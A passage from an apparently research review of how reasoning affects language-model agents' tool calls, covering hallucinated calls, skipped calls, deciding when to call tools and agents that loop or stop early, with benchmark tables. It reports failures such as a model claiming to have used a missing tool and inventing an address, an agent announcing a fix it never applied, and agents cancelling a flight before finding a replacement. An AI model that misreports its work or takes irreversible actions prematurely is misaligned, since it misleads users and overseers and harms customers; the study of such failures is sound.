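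Training may do better. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples selected with a reward that accounted for efficiency. The model learned to reason much less often and more briefly while keeping its accuracy on tool calls. When it was trained on preferred and rejected answers without this selection, it still reasoned every time.

*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) found a larger effect when it compared the standard Qwen3-4B with its reasoning variant on function calling. The reasoning variant was more accurate in 96 of 112 comparisons, and the gap was widest for requests in Arabic, where the standard model often scored close to zero. The two models were trained separately, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with the gains on user-contributed requests. Reasoning may help more with working out what the user wants than with matching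 a clear request to a function.

Stronger models don't always benefit from reasoning. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, found that most models improved with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, both leading models early that year, did not. In one example, Claude's first query fails. Without reasoning, it adjusts the parameters and gets the right information, but with reasoning on, it tries to work out alternative locations instead of using the ones in the request.

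Reasoning can harm search queries in the same way. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that settles on a guess about part of the question while reasoning, then writes a query to confirm it. Without reasoning, the same model sends a neutral query and finds the answer in one call. Both examples are single cases chosen to illustrate a failure, so they don't show how common it is. They do suggest checking logs for arguments that appear in neither the request nor any tool result.

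### Putting the reasoning inside the call

The 1.5B model in Qi's experiment gained nothing on arguments from reasoning about the task in general. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, aimed at the arguments directly by adding a text field called "think" to every function. The model fills in this field first and the ordinary arguments afterwards, and the harness removes it before running the function. If $x$ is the request, $C$ the context and $P$ the set of arguments, the model generates the call as

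$$\Pr(\text{think}, P \mid x, C) = \Pr(\text{think} \mid x, C)\,\Pr(P \mid x, C, \text{think}).$$

The method also gives an argument its own reasoning field if the argument's complexity score is high enough. The score combines the argument's dependence on other arguments, its data type and how strict its validation rules are. A database query, for example, might need one reason for the choice of table and another for the filter.

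Wei, Peng and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real web services. Adding the new field raised the share of tasks completed by about two points for every model, from 57.5% to 59.2% for GPT-4o and from 27.3% to 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks allowed up to ten calls, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on a single call. The models in the comparison group already reasoned between calls in the ReAct style, so the two points are the gain over that reasoning. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the experimenters refined the field's wording over five rounds.

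The effect looked much bigger when GPT-4o compared the arguments side by side. It preferred those written with the extra field in 69.6% of cases and those without it in 18.2%. Apparently, arguments that a judge finds better don't often change whether the task succeeds. The cases where GPT-4o preferred the ordinary call typically involved simple functions with one parameter, for which the extra reasoning only added complications. A developer could therefore add the field to a few functions with several interdependent arguments and leave simple ones like `get_reservation_details` unchanged.

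### What training examples teach

How a model reasons before a call depends partly on the examples it learned from. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It had two tools, one to zoom in on part of an image and one to run Python code. The model first trained by imitating 2,000 example trajectories, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

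Examples with a single tool call averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before the call, while those with four or more calls averaged 161 before each one. Hu and colleagues took the set with many calls and kept the 320 trajectories with the most reasoning per call, repeating them to keep the total amount of training text about the same. After both stages, accuracy over five benchmarks was 69.75%, compared with 66.24% for the full set. Keeping the trajectories with the most total reasoning instead gave an accuracy of 65.15%. A trajectory with many calls can contain a lot of reasoning in total, even if there is little before each call.

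Not all of the improvement comes from the reasoning. A random selection that matched the 320 trajectories in source, tool, number of calls and length reached 68.39%, which leaves 1.4 points for reasoning per call. The test has 6,431 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Another training run could easily change that margin.

In a second experiment, the researchers took a larger selection of 720 trajectories and deleted sentences from the middle of each passage of reasoning before a tool call until about half of it remained. They left the rest of each example unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.92% to 65.85%, and it dropped on all five benchmarks. The deleted sentences often explained why the call was necessary. A shortened example might still include the instruction to zoom in on a chart's axis but omit that the answer depends on the units printed there. This is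 better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters, although cutting out the middle also makes a passage less coherent, and the model trained on the shortened examples was shown each tool call twice as often.

This reasoning helps a model work out what to calculate, as one chart question shows. The question requires a percentage of total revenue across four generations of mobile network. The model trained on the full set mistakes the 4G revenue, 540, for the total and writes working code that divides by it. The model trained on the selected examples first adds up all four generations to get 815, and its code returns the correct 92.02%. In a sample of runs on two mathematics benchmarks, GPT-6.1-Sol judged that the model trained on the selected examples chose a suitable tool with suitable arguments in 35.5% and 65.6% of its calls, compared with 21.5% and 57.1% for the model trained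 on the full set.

The selection also affected whether having tools was an advantage at all. Let $I$ be the probability that the model uses a tool on a question, $C$ its accuracy when it does, and $D$ its accuracy when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is then $A = IC + (1-I)D$. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, trajectories become more common in proportion to how far their reward exceeds $A$, so $I$ changes at the rate $I(C-A)$. Substituting for $A$ gives

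$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use therefore spreads only while it produces more correct answers than answering directly. The model trained on the full set used tools on 51% of the test questions before reinforcement learning and on 5% afterwards, and it still scored 2.7 points lower with tools available than without. The model trained on the selected examples scored 1.2 points higher with tools available. Some of that gain can't come from the tool calls, because on the chart benchmark, having tools available raised the model's accuracy by one point even though it used them on only 0.6% of the questions.

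## Deciding whether to call a tool at all

A model that always calls a function loses no points for doing so on BFCL's Multiple tasks, but with real requests an agent has to decide whether to call one. A customer may want something that none of the agent's tools can do, in which case the agent should say so. Or the customer may ask a question that the agent could answer from memory but should look up. Anything that makes an agent more likely to call tools will tend to reduce missed calls and increase pointless ones. Someone who measures only one of these errors can therefore mistake a change in how often the agent calls tools for better judgement.

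### Calls when no tool fits

Tool hallucination means calling a tool that doesn't exist, or using an irrelevant one as if it fitted the request. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning makes it more common. They took 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write requests that a model could meet only by using them. Then they removed the tools. In one test, the model has no tools and the user asks for the missing one by name. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the right response is to admit that the tool is missing.

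When asked to find a restaurant with a `get_restaurant_address` tool that it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". A version of the model with extra training in reasoning about tools was asked to reroute a vehicle but had only a sensor-calibration tool. It called the tool, reasoning that updating the calibration "might help in choosing the best route". The original model made the same call with a similar justification but no reasoning trace, so the reasoning may not have caused the mistake.

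The table shows how often each model hallucinated, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Difference between the two versions | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off or on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off or on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Separate reasoning version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
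| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Separate reasoning version | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2 | Separate reasoning version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Separate reasoning version | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |

All 16 differences are in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance. The size of the effect is much less certain. Some of the largest increases are in the distilled models, which learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but their training changed more than whether they reason. Only the two models in the top rows were tested with reasoning both off and on. Their four comparisons include one large gap, with Qwen3-8B hallucinating on 61 more of the 296 requests when it reasoned and was given an irrelevant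 tool. The other three gaps are 4, 11 and 12 requests.

Reasoning may not fully explain the large gap in the irrelevant-tool test, because the prompt may also have changed for Qwen3-8B. Yin and colleagues told reasoning models to think and then call functions, and told the others just to call functions. Both prompts added "if needed", but neither said that the model could decline, which probably raised the rates for every model. In the no-tools test, all models had the same one-line prompt, and the gaps between reasoning on and off were only 4 and 11 requests.

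DeepSeek-R1, which is also one of the models in the table, graded the responses. Yin and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and agreed with the vast majority. The grading instructions count any direct answer as a hallucination, even if the model never mentions a tool. This is defensible because human reviewers had removed requests that a model could answer from its own knowledge. But the total then combines invented answers with invented tool calls, which a developer would handle differently. A harness can reject a call to a nonexistent tool, but it can't easily detect an invented answer, such as a false address.

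### What training adds, and what it takes to undo it

Yin and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks that require combining several tools. One copy had to write a reasoning trace before acting, and the other had to call tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same. The team then tried to repair the copy that had learned to reason.

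| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Trained with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained with reasoning, then preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

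The gap between 41.4% and 90.2% is large, but the copy that reasoned also learned far more from its training, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other copy. Every training task supplied the tools it required, so declining was never rewarded. A model that gets better at such tasks may also learn more thoroughly that the right tool is always available. Comparing the two copies when their rewards were equal would help separate this effect from that of reasoning.

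A second experiment makes it harder to blame the tool tasks alone. Yin and colleagues trained the same model to reason about the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which involve no tools, and hallucination still rose in both tests. (Every GSM8K problem has an answer, though, so this training didn't reward admitting defeat either.)

Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the damage. The model trained to reason about tools improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the tools are available. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points. A developer who looked only at these results would have chosen the version that hallucinated on every request in the irrelevant-tool test.

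The prompt warned the model not to use any tools "that are not explicitly provided", but the warning made almost no difference. This is unsurprising in the irrelevant-tool test, because the irrelevant tool was explicitly provided. An instruction to decline when no tool fits would have been a fairer test of whether prompting helps.

Preference training worked better. Yin and colleagues trained the model to favour the better of two responses, which was an honest admission when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. This undid more than half of the increase in hallucination, but also a little under half of the gain in reward. They conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, but one training recipe on one 7B model can't establish that. Even here, the preference-trained model received more reward than the version trained without reasoning,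 though it also hallucinated more.

### Tests on newer models

Whether a model calls tools that don't exist may now depend partly on how it writes its calls. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 322 hallucinated calls in a test of ten hosted models. The calls to nonexistent tools were concentrated where the models wrote their calls as unconstrained JSON. Combining tools from several servers into one list caused further errors, even in leading models that had made none with a single server's tools, because names from different servers can collide.

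Reasoning may help agents avoid calling tools that don't exist. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares two models that operate a computer through screenshots and optional tools. The model without reasoning made 97 calls to nonexistent tools, while the one with reasoning made none. However, all 97 calls came from two of the 309 tasks, and the models also differ in other ways. The result also conflicts with Qi's finding that a small model invented more functions when it reasoned at length.

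Checking names doesn't prevent calls to tools that are real but irrelevant. When *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered models only irrelevant tools, the leading models still made calls in 19.8% of cases on average, and the error rate among open models reached 37.5%. In *ToolMATH* (2026), which uses mathematics problems, GPT-5 made calls on 0.3% of problems when all the tools were distractors, compared with 15.2% for Claude 4.6 and 17.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models still got about 98% or 99% of the answers right, so these calls did little harm.

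The consequences are worse when a call changes something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record. The agent should act in one version and decline or ask for clarification in the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents recognized the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found that there was no suitable alternative.

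These results show that strong recent models still act when they shouldn't. Because the comparison is between models rather than reasoning settings, it doesn't show whether turning reasoning down would help.

### Calls that reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can also replace a call that the agent needed to make. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* gives several examples from a system in which Qwen3-8B plans the work and passes tool tasks to helper models. In one, the planner works through a calculation in its reasoning and confidently gives a wrong answer. Without reasoning, it sends the calculation to the code tool and gets it right. In another, the question depends on a particular version of an online document, and the planner reasons that it can't reach the document and returns a disclaimer without trying a search. The distorted search query described earlier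 comes from the same set, and in all three cases the model treated something it had written as if it had checked it.

Reasoning can also prevent futile tool calls. Asked about a line of dialogue in an online video, the planner without reasoning called a nonexistent `video_analysis` tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it detected that the tool didn't exist and found the line with one web search.

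These cases were hand-picked, so averages are more informative. When the planner reasoned, the system averaged 1.1 tool calls per question instead of 2.7, yet accuracy rose on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without planner reasoning | Accuracy with planner reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistance) | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 58.6% |
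| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several searches) | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Tool calls fell to zero on the mathematics problems and from 72 to 5 on the science questions. The system still searched heavily on MuSiQue, where it has to look up facts. Most of the eliminated calls were apparently unnecessary.

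When a model is trained to search, reasoning can reduce both the number of searches it makes and its scores. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) examines Search-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search. Models trained with reasoning enabled made fewer searches per run and wrote much more reasoning. Their average scores were slightly lower, with the largest drops on several kinds of question that need more than one search. Reasoning generally improved average scores for methods that only prompt a model to search.

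Skipping necessary tool calls is common across current models. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that didn't. The tools returned values that contradicted what a model would probably remember, so answering from memory would give the wrong result. The models skipped between 12% and 29% of the calls they needed. Seventeen of them rarely made the opposite error, calling a tool on fewer than 2% of the questions that didn't require one, but two older Llama models did so on 78% and 98%.

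In Soni's results, Qwen2.5-32B skipped 12.1% of the calls it needed to make, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size from the same company, skipped 16.0%. This is the closest Soni's results come to comparing models with and without reasoning. Part of the gap may be an artefact of the test, because Soni limited every response to 1,024 tokens and counted any response without a valid call as a skip. A reasoning model that ran out of tokens before reaching its call would therefore be counted as skipping it.

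### Asking first whether a tool is needed

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to reason about whether it needs a tool before it acts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using 2,250 tasks ranging from easy sums and well-known facts to trillion-scale arithmetic and facts about invented places. They ran six models three times each, with and without the instruction.

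Without the instruction, models often called tools even for the easy tasks. With it, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.0%. Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%, so some of the calls it skipped had been necessary.

Two Llama models did far worse, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama-3.3-70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. They described the calls they were going to make but almost never made a valid one. They were failing to produce the call rather than choosing not to call a tool. A developer can detect this failure by searching the logs for runs that mention a tool without calling it.

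Reasoning was more useful when Sun and colleagues also told the models that tools were expensive. Under that instruction, Qwen3-14B made just over 1,000 calls whether or not it reasoned first, but it got 85.5% of the tasks right with reasoning and 77.3% without. Reasoning may have helped it choose its calls better, or helped it solve the remaining tasks without tools.

Reasoning first can help small models a lot even when they work without tools. On a separate set of tasks with three dependent steps, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 21.2% to 55.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped the model plan chains of tool calls. But the model made fewer than one call per task on average, so most of the improvement must have come from working without tools.

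They also found that a model's internal activations, read before it writes anything, predict well whether it needs a tool. Given one task that required a tool and one that didn't, a simple classifier ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues used its prediction to write the opening sentence of the model's response, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, a better trade-off than asking the models to reason. The tasks may have been easy to classify, since very large numbers and invented names are conspicuous. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker signal for ordinary factual questions, whose wording doesn't show how hard they are.

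Before telling four models to answer a question, Cheng and colleagues also asked them to write yes or no to whether they needed a tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the question at least once in ten attempts without one. Having to say yes or no first changed Qwen3-8B's decision to call a calculator on 49% of arithmetic problems. Its yes-or-no answers were only weakly related to whether it needed the calculator, but it acted against those answers just 2% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B said no to every question in a factual test and made no calls, although it needed a tool for 28% of them.

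A one-word answer influences the model's next action in the same way a reasoning trace does. The model tends to follow its written judgement even when that judgement is bad, so asking for a judgement is only worthwhile if the model can tell what it doesn't know.

Even a leading model may not gain much from deciding for itself whether to call a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 describe 500 people, places and other entities with web search available. It searched for 32% of them and scored 0.85, the same as when it couldn't search at all. When forced to search every time, it scored 0.86. Choosing the better of the no-search and forced-search responses for each entity in hindsight would have given 0.94, but that overstates what better decisions could achieve, because GPT-5.5's responses vary randomly between attempts and the better of two would beat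 the average even if searching made no difference.

If a developer knows in advance that an answer must come from a record, the model doesn't have to decide whether to look it up. At the airline, the harness could refuse any call to `update_reservation_flights` until `get_reservation_details` has returned the same booking. That guarantees the lookup, though the agent still has to notice that the ticket is basic economy.

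## Making progress and stopping at the right time

An agent can make a sensible choice at every call and still fail to complete the task, because it loses track of what it has tried or stops too early. Longer tasks also give it more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time but can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. Reasoning between steps could help by keeping the plan in the context and by catching mistakes while the agent can still correct them. But the agent could also end up reasoning instead of acting.

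### Acting with and without thoughts

The claim that thoughts help agents on long tasks goes back to the ReAct paper. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, two versions of the same handwritten examples, one with thoughts and one without. The longest tasks were in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 steps.

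On 134 of these games, the agent succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompts that included thoughts. Even with the worst of the six, it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. The gains were much smaller when the model looked things up on Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true.

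Yao and colleagues observed that the household agent without thoughts failed to break its goal into parts or lost track of the state of the room. When they limited the thoughts to describing the current situation and what remained to be done, the best prompt reached a 53% success rate, and the agent often misjudged whether it had finished one part of the task. But on tasks that involved moving two objects, where keeping track should help, the best prompts with and without thoughts both succeeded 41% of the time.

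Yao and colleagues stopped each HotpotQA run after seven steps and found that allowing more did not help. Fewer than 1% of the correct runs used all seven, so an agent still searching at that point would probably not have found the answer with more time. When a run ended without an answer, they used a majority vote among 21 chains of reasoning written without tools. This raised accuracy from 27.4% to 35.1%, although the vote alone reached 33.4%.

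Newer models did not reproduce the household result. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, GPT-4 did better with a stock phrase than with real thoughts, but there was no condition without any thoughts. The same researchers added one in the published paper, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025). The table shows success rates in the household, with a later version of GPT-4 than in the earlier results.

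| Model | No thoughts | Thoughts between actions | All thoughts at the start | Stock phrase | Examples with failed actions | Examples of a different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 6.6% |

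GPT-4 solved 70% of the tasks without thoughts and 26.7% with them, which reverses the original finding by a larger margin than the original difference. The results for the two models that did better with thoughts are less convincing. Claude Opus solved only 8 more of the 60 tasks with thoughts. GPT-3.5-Instruct improved by less than 7 percentage points, and the preprint gave its score with thoughts as 44.7%, which would leave almost no improvement.

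One failed run shows how thoughts can keep an agent from finishing a task. The agent has to put a pencil on a shelf, and it finds the pencil easily. It then reasons that shelf 1 is empty, so it needs to find another shelf. Shelf 2 already has a mug on it, so the agent moves on again. After more reasoning like this, it concludes that no location in the room is accepting the pencil, and the run fails. When the examples have all their thoughts at the start, the agent writes a single plan (find the pencil, take it, put it on a shelf) and succeeds.

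Placing the thoughts at the start helped all the OpenAI models, so the gain in the original paper can't depend on interleaving thoughts with actions. Planning may still help, since the agent wrote a plan before its first action. The agent was also working in a room that changes only when the agent changes it. A customer-service agent can't write all its thoughts in advance, because it doesn't yet know what the booking contains.

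After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct followed it with an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80% of the time. When Bhambri and colleagues added two invalid actions to the examples, along with the simulator's reply that nothing happens, GPT-4's score rose from 26.7% to 60%. This was a larger gain than GPT-4 got from moving the thoughts. The original examples never showed a failed action, so the model may have lacked a pattern for continuing after one.

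When both examples came from a different kind of household task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, as the last column shows, even though the tasks share most of their actions. In another test, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of moving one object but had to move two, and its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. These results support the researchers' earlier conclusion that the models were mostly imitating similar examples. Imitation explains why the prompts work at all, but it can't explain the original gain from adding thoughts, because Yao and colleagues used equally similar examples with and without them.

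Some of these scores also reflect how well a model follows a text format from 2022. GPT-4o failed every household task in every version, partly because it wrote justifications before its actions, which the software couldn't parse. No model exceeded 8% in WebShop, which is too low to compare prompts. Yao and colleagues had already found that ReAct gave the worst results of four methods when they prompted PaLM's smaller versions to use it, but the best when they trained those models on 3,000 successful trajectories.

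### Runs that never end

A more recent comparison found a large effect on finishing. *Compositional Investigation*, a paper by Dhatri C and Yashwanth for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested agents on faults in a system of several cooperating services. An agent had to gather evidence, connect events across services, find the faulty code and edit it. A program then tried to reproduce the original fault, so a convincing diagnosis did not count without a working repair.

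Three models with reasoning each fixed all five incidents, while three without it each fixed only one, and most of their failures were runs that never terminated. Both groups included the same base model, grok-4-1-fast. Dhatri C and Yashwanth argue that reasoning makes an agent commit to intermediate conclusions and move on to the next stage. This is plausible because an agent that never writes down which service is at fault can keep reading logs indefinitely. But the scores would look the same if the versions without reasoning had trouble producing valid tool calls, a problem Anthropic warns of in some of its own models.

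Five incidents are also very few. If reasoning made no difference to grok-4-1-fast, its six successes would fall at random among its ten results. All five reasoning runs succeed in only five of the $\binom{10}{6} = 210$ possible arrangements, a probability of about 0.024. Fisher's exact test adds the probability of the equally lopsided result in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

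Fisher's test treats the ten results as unrelated, but both versions of the model were tested on the same five incidents. A paired test excludes the incident that both versions fixed and uses the four that only the reasoning version fixed. If each version were equally likely to be the one that fixed each of these, the probability that the same version would fix all four would be $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$. Even five out of five would give 0.0625, so no result on five shared incidents could pass the threshold in this test. The other four models show an effect in the same direction, but they were tested on the same incidents too, so their results are little evidence of whether the effect would hold on a sixth.

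A companion abstract (Dhatri C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*) reports identical scores, apparently from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. It also points out that graders who read only an agent's report would miss runs that fail to terminate.

If an agent fixes a bug but doesn't stop, whether the run counts as a failure can depend on the harness. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes a software-repair agent, SWE-agent running on Qwen3.5 27B, that rarely ended a run by itself. In some runs it had already fixed the bug but kept working until the budget ran out, and the harness then submitted the changes made so far. When the agent started with a written diagnosis of the bug's cause, its success rate on 300 bugs rose from 23.0% to 54.3%, although stopping remained a problem.

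Submitting unfinished work is a low-risk remedy when the result is a patch that someone can test. But an airline agent that continues after making the right change to a booking may change it again, and the harness could not determine which version the customer wanted.

Reasoning can use up the token budget before a run finishes. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of GAIA's 165 tasks. Qwen3.5-4B reached it on 75, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has no training in reasoning, on 10. The highest accuracy was 12.12%, so all three agents were too weak for the benchmark. Still, a developer who counted only tool calls would have missed why Phi-4-reasoning's runs were ending.

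### Giving up and running out of steps

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that more reasoning helps agents finish. The benchmark gives agents a simulated computer system with 28 tools, but replaces each tool's name with a code such as `fn_d588` and disguises its arguments and outputs, so the agent has to call a tool to find out what it does. Each episode contains five tasks, such as finding a passcode, and the agent completes the episode only if it solves all five. It has 100 actions per task and can end the episode at any time.

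In a harder version, seven of the codes swap functions between tasks, so a code that used to read files might now ping a server. Few real systems make tools this hard to identify, and Toh and colleagues describe disguising the names as a worst case. With ordinary names, most of the models they tested completed at least 90% of the episodes.

They ran two models at different levels of reasoning effort, with 20 episodes for each combination.

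| Model | Codes | Episodes completed, low effort | Episodes completed, high effort | How the low-effort failures ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed | 55% | 100% | 9 quit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changing | 10% | 90% | 18 quit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fixed | 85% | 100% | 3 reached the action limit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Changing | 60% | 100% | 8 reached the action limit |

Gemini's gains are much harder to attribute to chance than those on the five software incidents. With fixed codes, the high-effort agent completed all nine episodes that the low-effort agent had failed, and the same paired test gives a p-value of about 0.004.

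The last column shows that higher effort solved a different problem for each model. At low effort, Gemini quit before reaching the action limit in every failed episode, while Claude never quit. Raising the limit might therefore have prevented some of Claude's failures but none of Gemini's. A developer who recorded only success or failure would not know which model a higher limit could help.

Higher effort kept Gemini working and made Claude's search less repetitive. When the codes changed, Claude tried nearly all 28 tools at every effort level, but its calls to tools it had already explored fell from 164 at low effort to 134 at medium and 132 at high. Gemini's result may not be due to better reasoning, because an effort setting may affect how much work of any kind a model does, not just how long it reasons. If so, an agent could quit at low effort without having reasoned badly.

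More effort did not mean more tokens per solved task. When the codes changed, Gemini used between 3,332 and 3,382 tokens per solved task at every effort level, counting failed episodes. Its low-effort episodes used fewer tokens mainly because it solved so little in them. Claude used the most tokens per solved task at low effort, 13,274, compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Toh and colleagues say the gains came with significantly higher token use, which is true of Gemini's total but not of either model's use per solved task.

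### More search or better search

The agents that finished may have done so without a clever method. When seven codes change places, they form a single loop, which an agent can exploit. Suppose it needs to read a file and calls the code that used to do so, but that code now pings a server. The agent's earlier results show which code used to ping servers, so it should call that one next. If that code now lists users, the agent should try the code that used to list users. Continuing this way, it will reach the file reader after at most six extra calls, without knowing in advance that the codes form a loop.

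A task needs four of the 28 tools. Sometimes none of the four has moved and the agent needs no extra calls, so the expected number after each change is

$$\left(1-\frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right)\times 6 \approx 4.25,$$

where the fraction is the probability that none of the four has moved. At high effort, Gemini used about 24 extra actions per task and Claude about 32. Trying the other codes at random would take 14 extra calls on average to find one missing tool.

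Toh and colleagues also checked whether an agent that had found a changed code called the next one in the loop within three actions. Claude did so 14.0% of the time at low effort and 14.1% at high effort, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, no better than random. Additional reasoning helped both models complete their search, but there is no sign that it led Claude to the shortcut.

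The figure of 4.25 calls is somewhat unfair to the agents, because it assumes that they had identified every tool before the first change. By the end of the first task, each had successfully called only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. They still had to explore the rest, so not all of their extra actions were wasted.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the agents missed the shortcut. It models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks whatever action looks best now without working out where it will lead several steps later. To an agent that needs to read a file, calling the code that used to ping servers looks pointless. The call helps only as part of a sequence of actions, which a greedy agent never evaluates.

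Written reasoning can prolong a loop. After one change of codes, Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling the code it had used to search for files, which now returned only empty results. Before each call, it wrote a new reason to try again, such as that the file's name might end in a number. A harness that looks for identical calls would miss this loop because the agent varied the search each time. Counting consecutive calls that return nothing new would catch it.

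### Reasoning in place of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* seems to point the other way. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, had 19 models attempt software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and analysed 4,018 trajectories by the abstract's count, or 3,908 by the count in the results. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment, and they describe three patterns:

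- **Planning without acting.** The agent writes increasingly elaborate plans but doesn't carry them out, even when there is an immediate error to fix.
- **Acting without waiting.** After a setback, the agent writes several actions at once, each of which assumes that the previous one worked.
- **Stopping on a prediction.** The agent ends the task because it expects its solution to work, or because it expects to fail, without checking.

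Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10, without being told whether the repair had worked. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20. Models with higher average scores repaired fewer bugs. Each additional point went with a success rate about 8 points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among the others. Reasoning models also had higher scores, at 3.5 on average compared with 2.2. (The introduction describes this as nearly three times higher, but it is about 1.6 times.)

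The correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. A hard bug gives an agent more to plan, more setbacks and more reason to give up, and is less likely to be fixed however the agent behaves. Weak models could produce the same pattern, since they would struggle more often and fix fewer bugs. In the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, the smaller models had higher overthinking scores.

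The overthinking score also overlaps with failure by definition. In one example in the judge's instructions, the code has an indentation error, and the agent announces that it has fixed the problem and ends the task without applying any fix. The example gets a 10, and the error remains in the code. An agent that applies the same unsuccessful fix three times in a row gets a 0, with the comment that being stuck in a loop is good. This fits the definition, because the agent waits for feedback each time, but it means that a low score doesn't guarantee progress.

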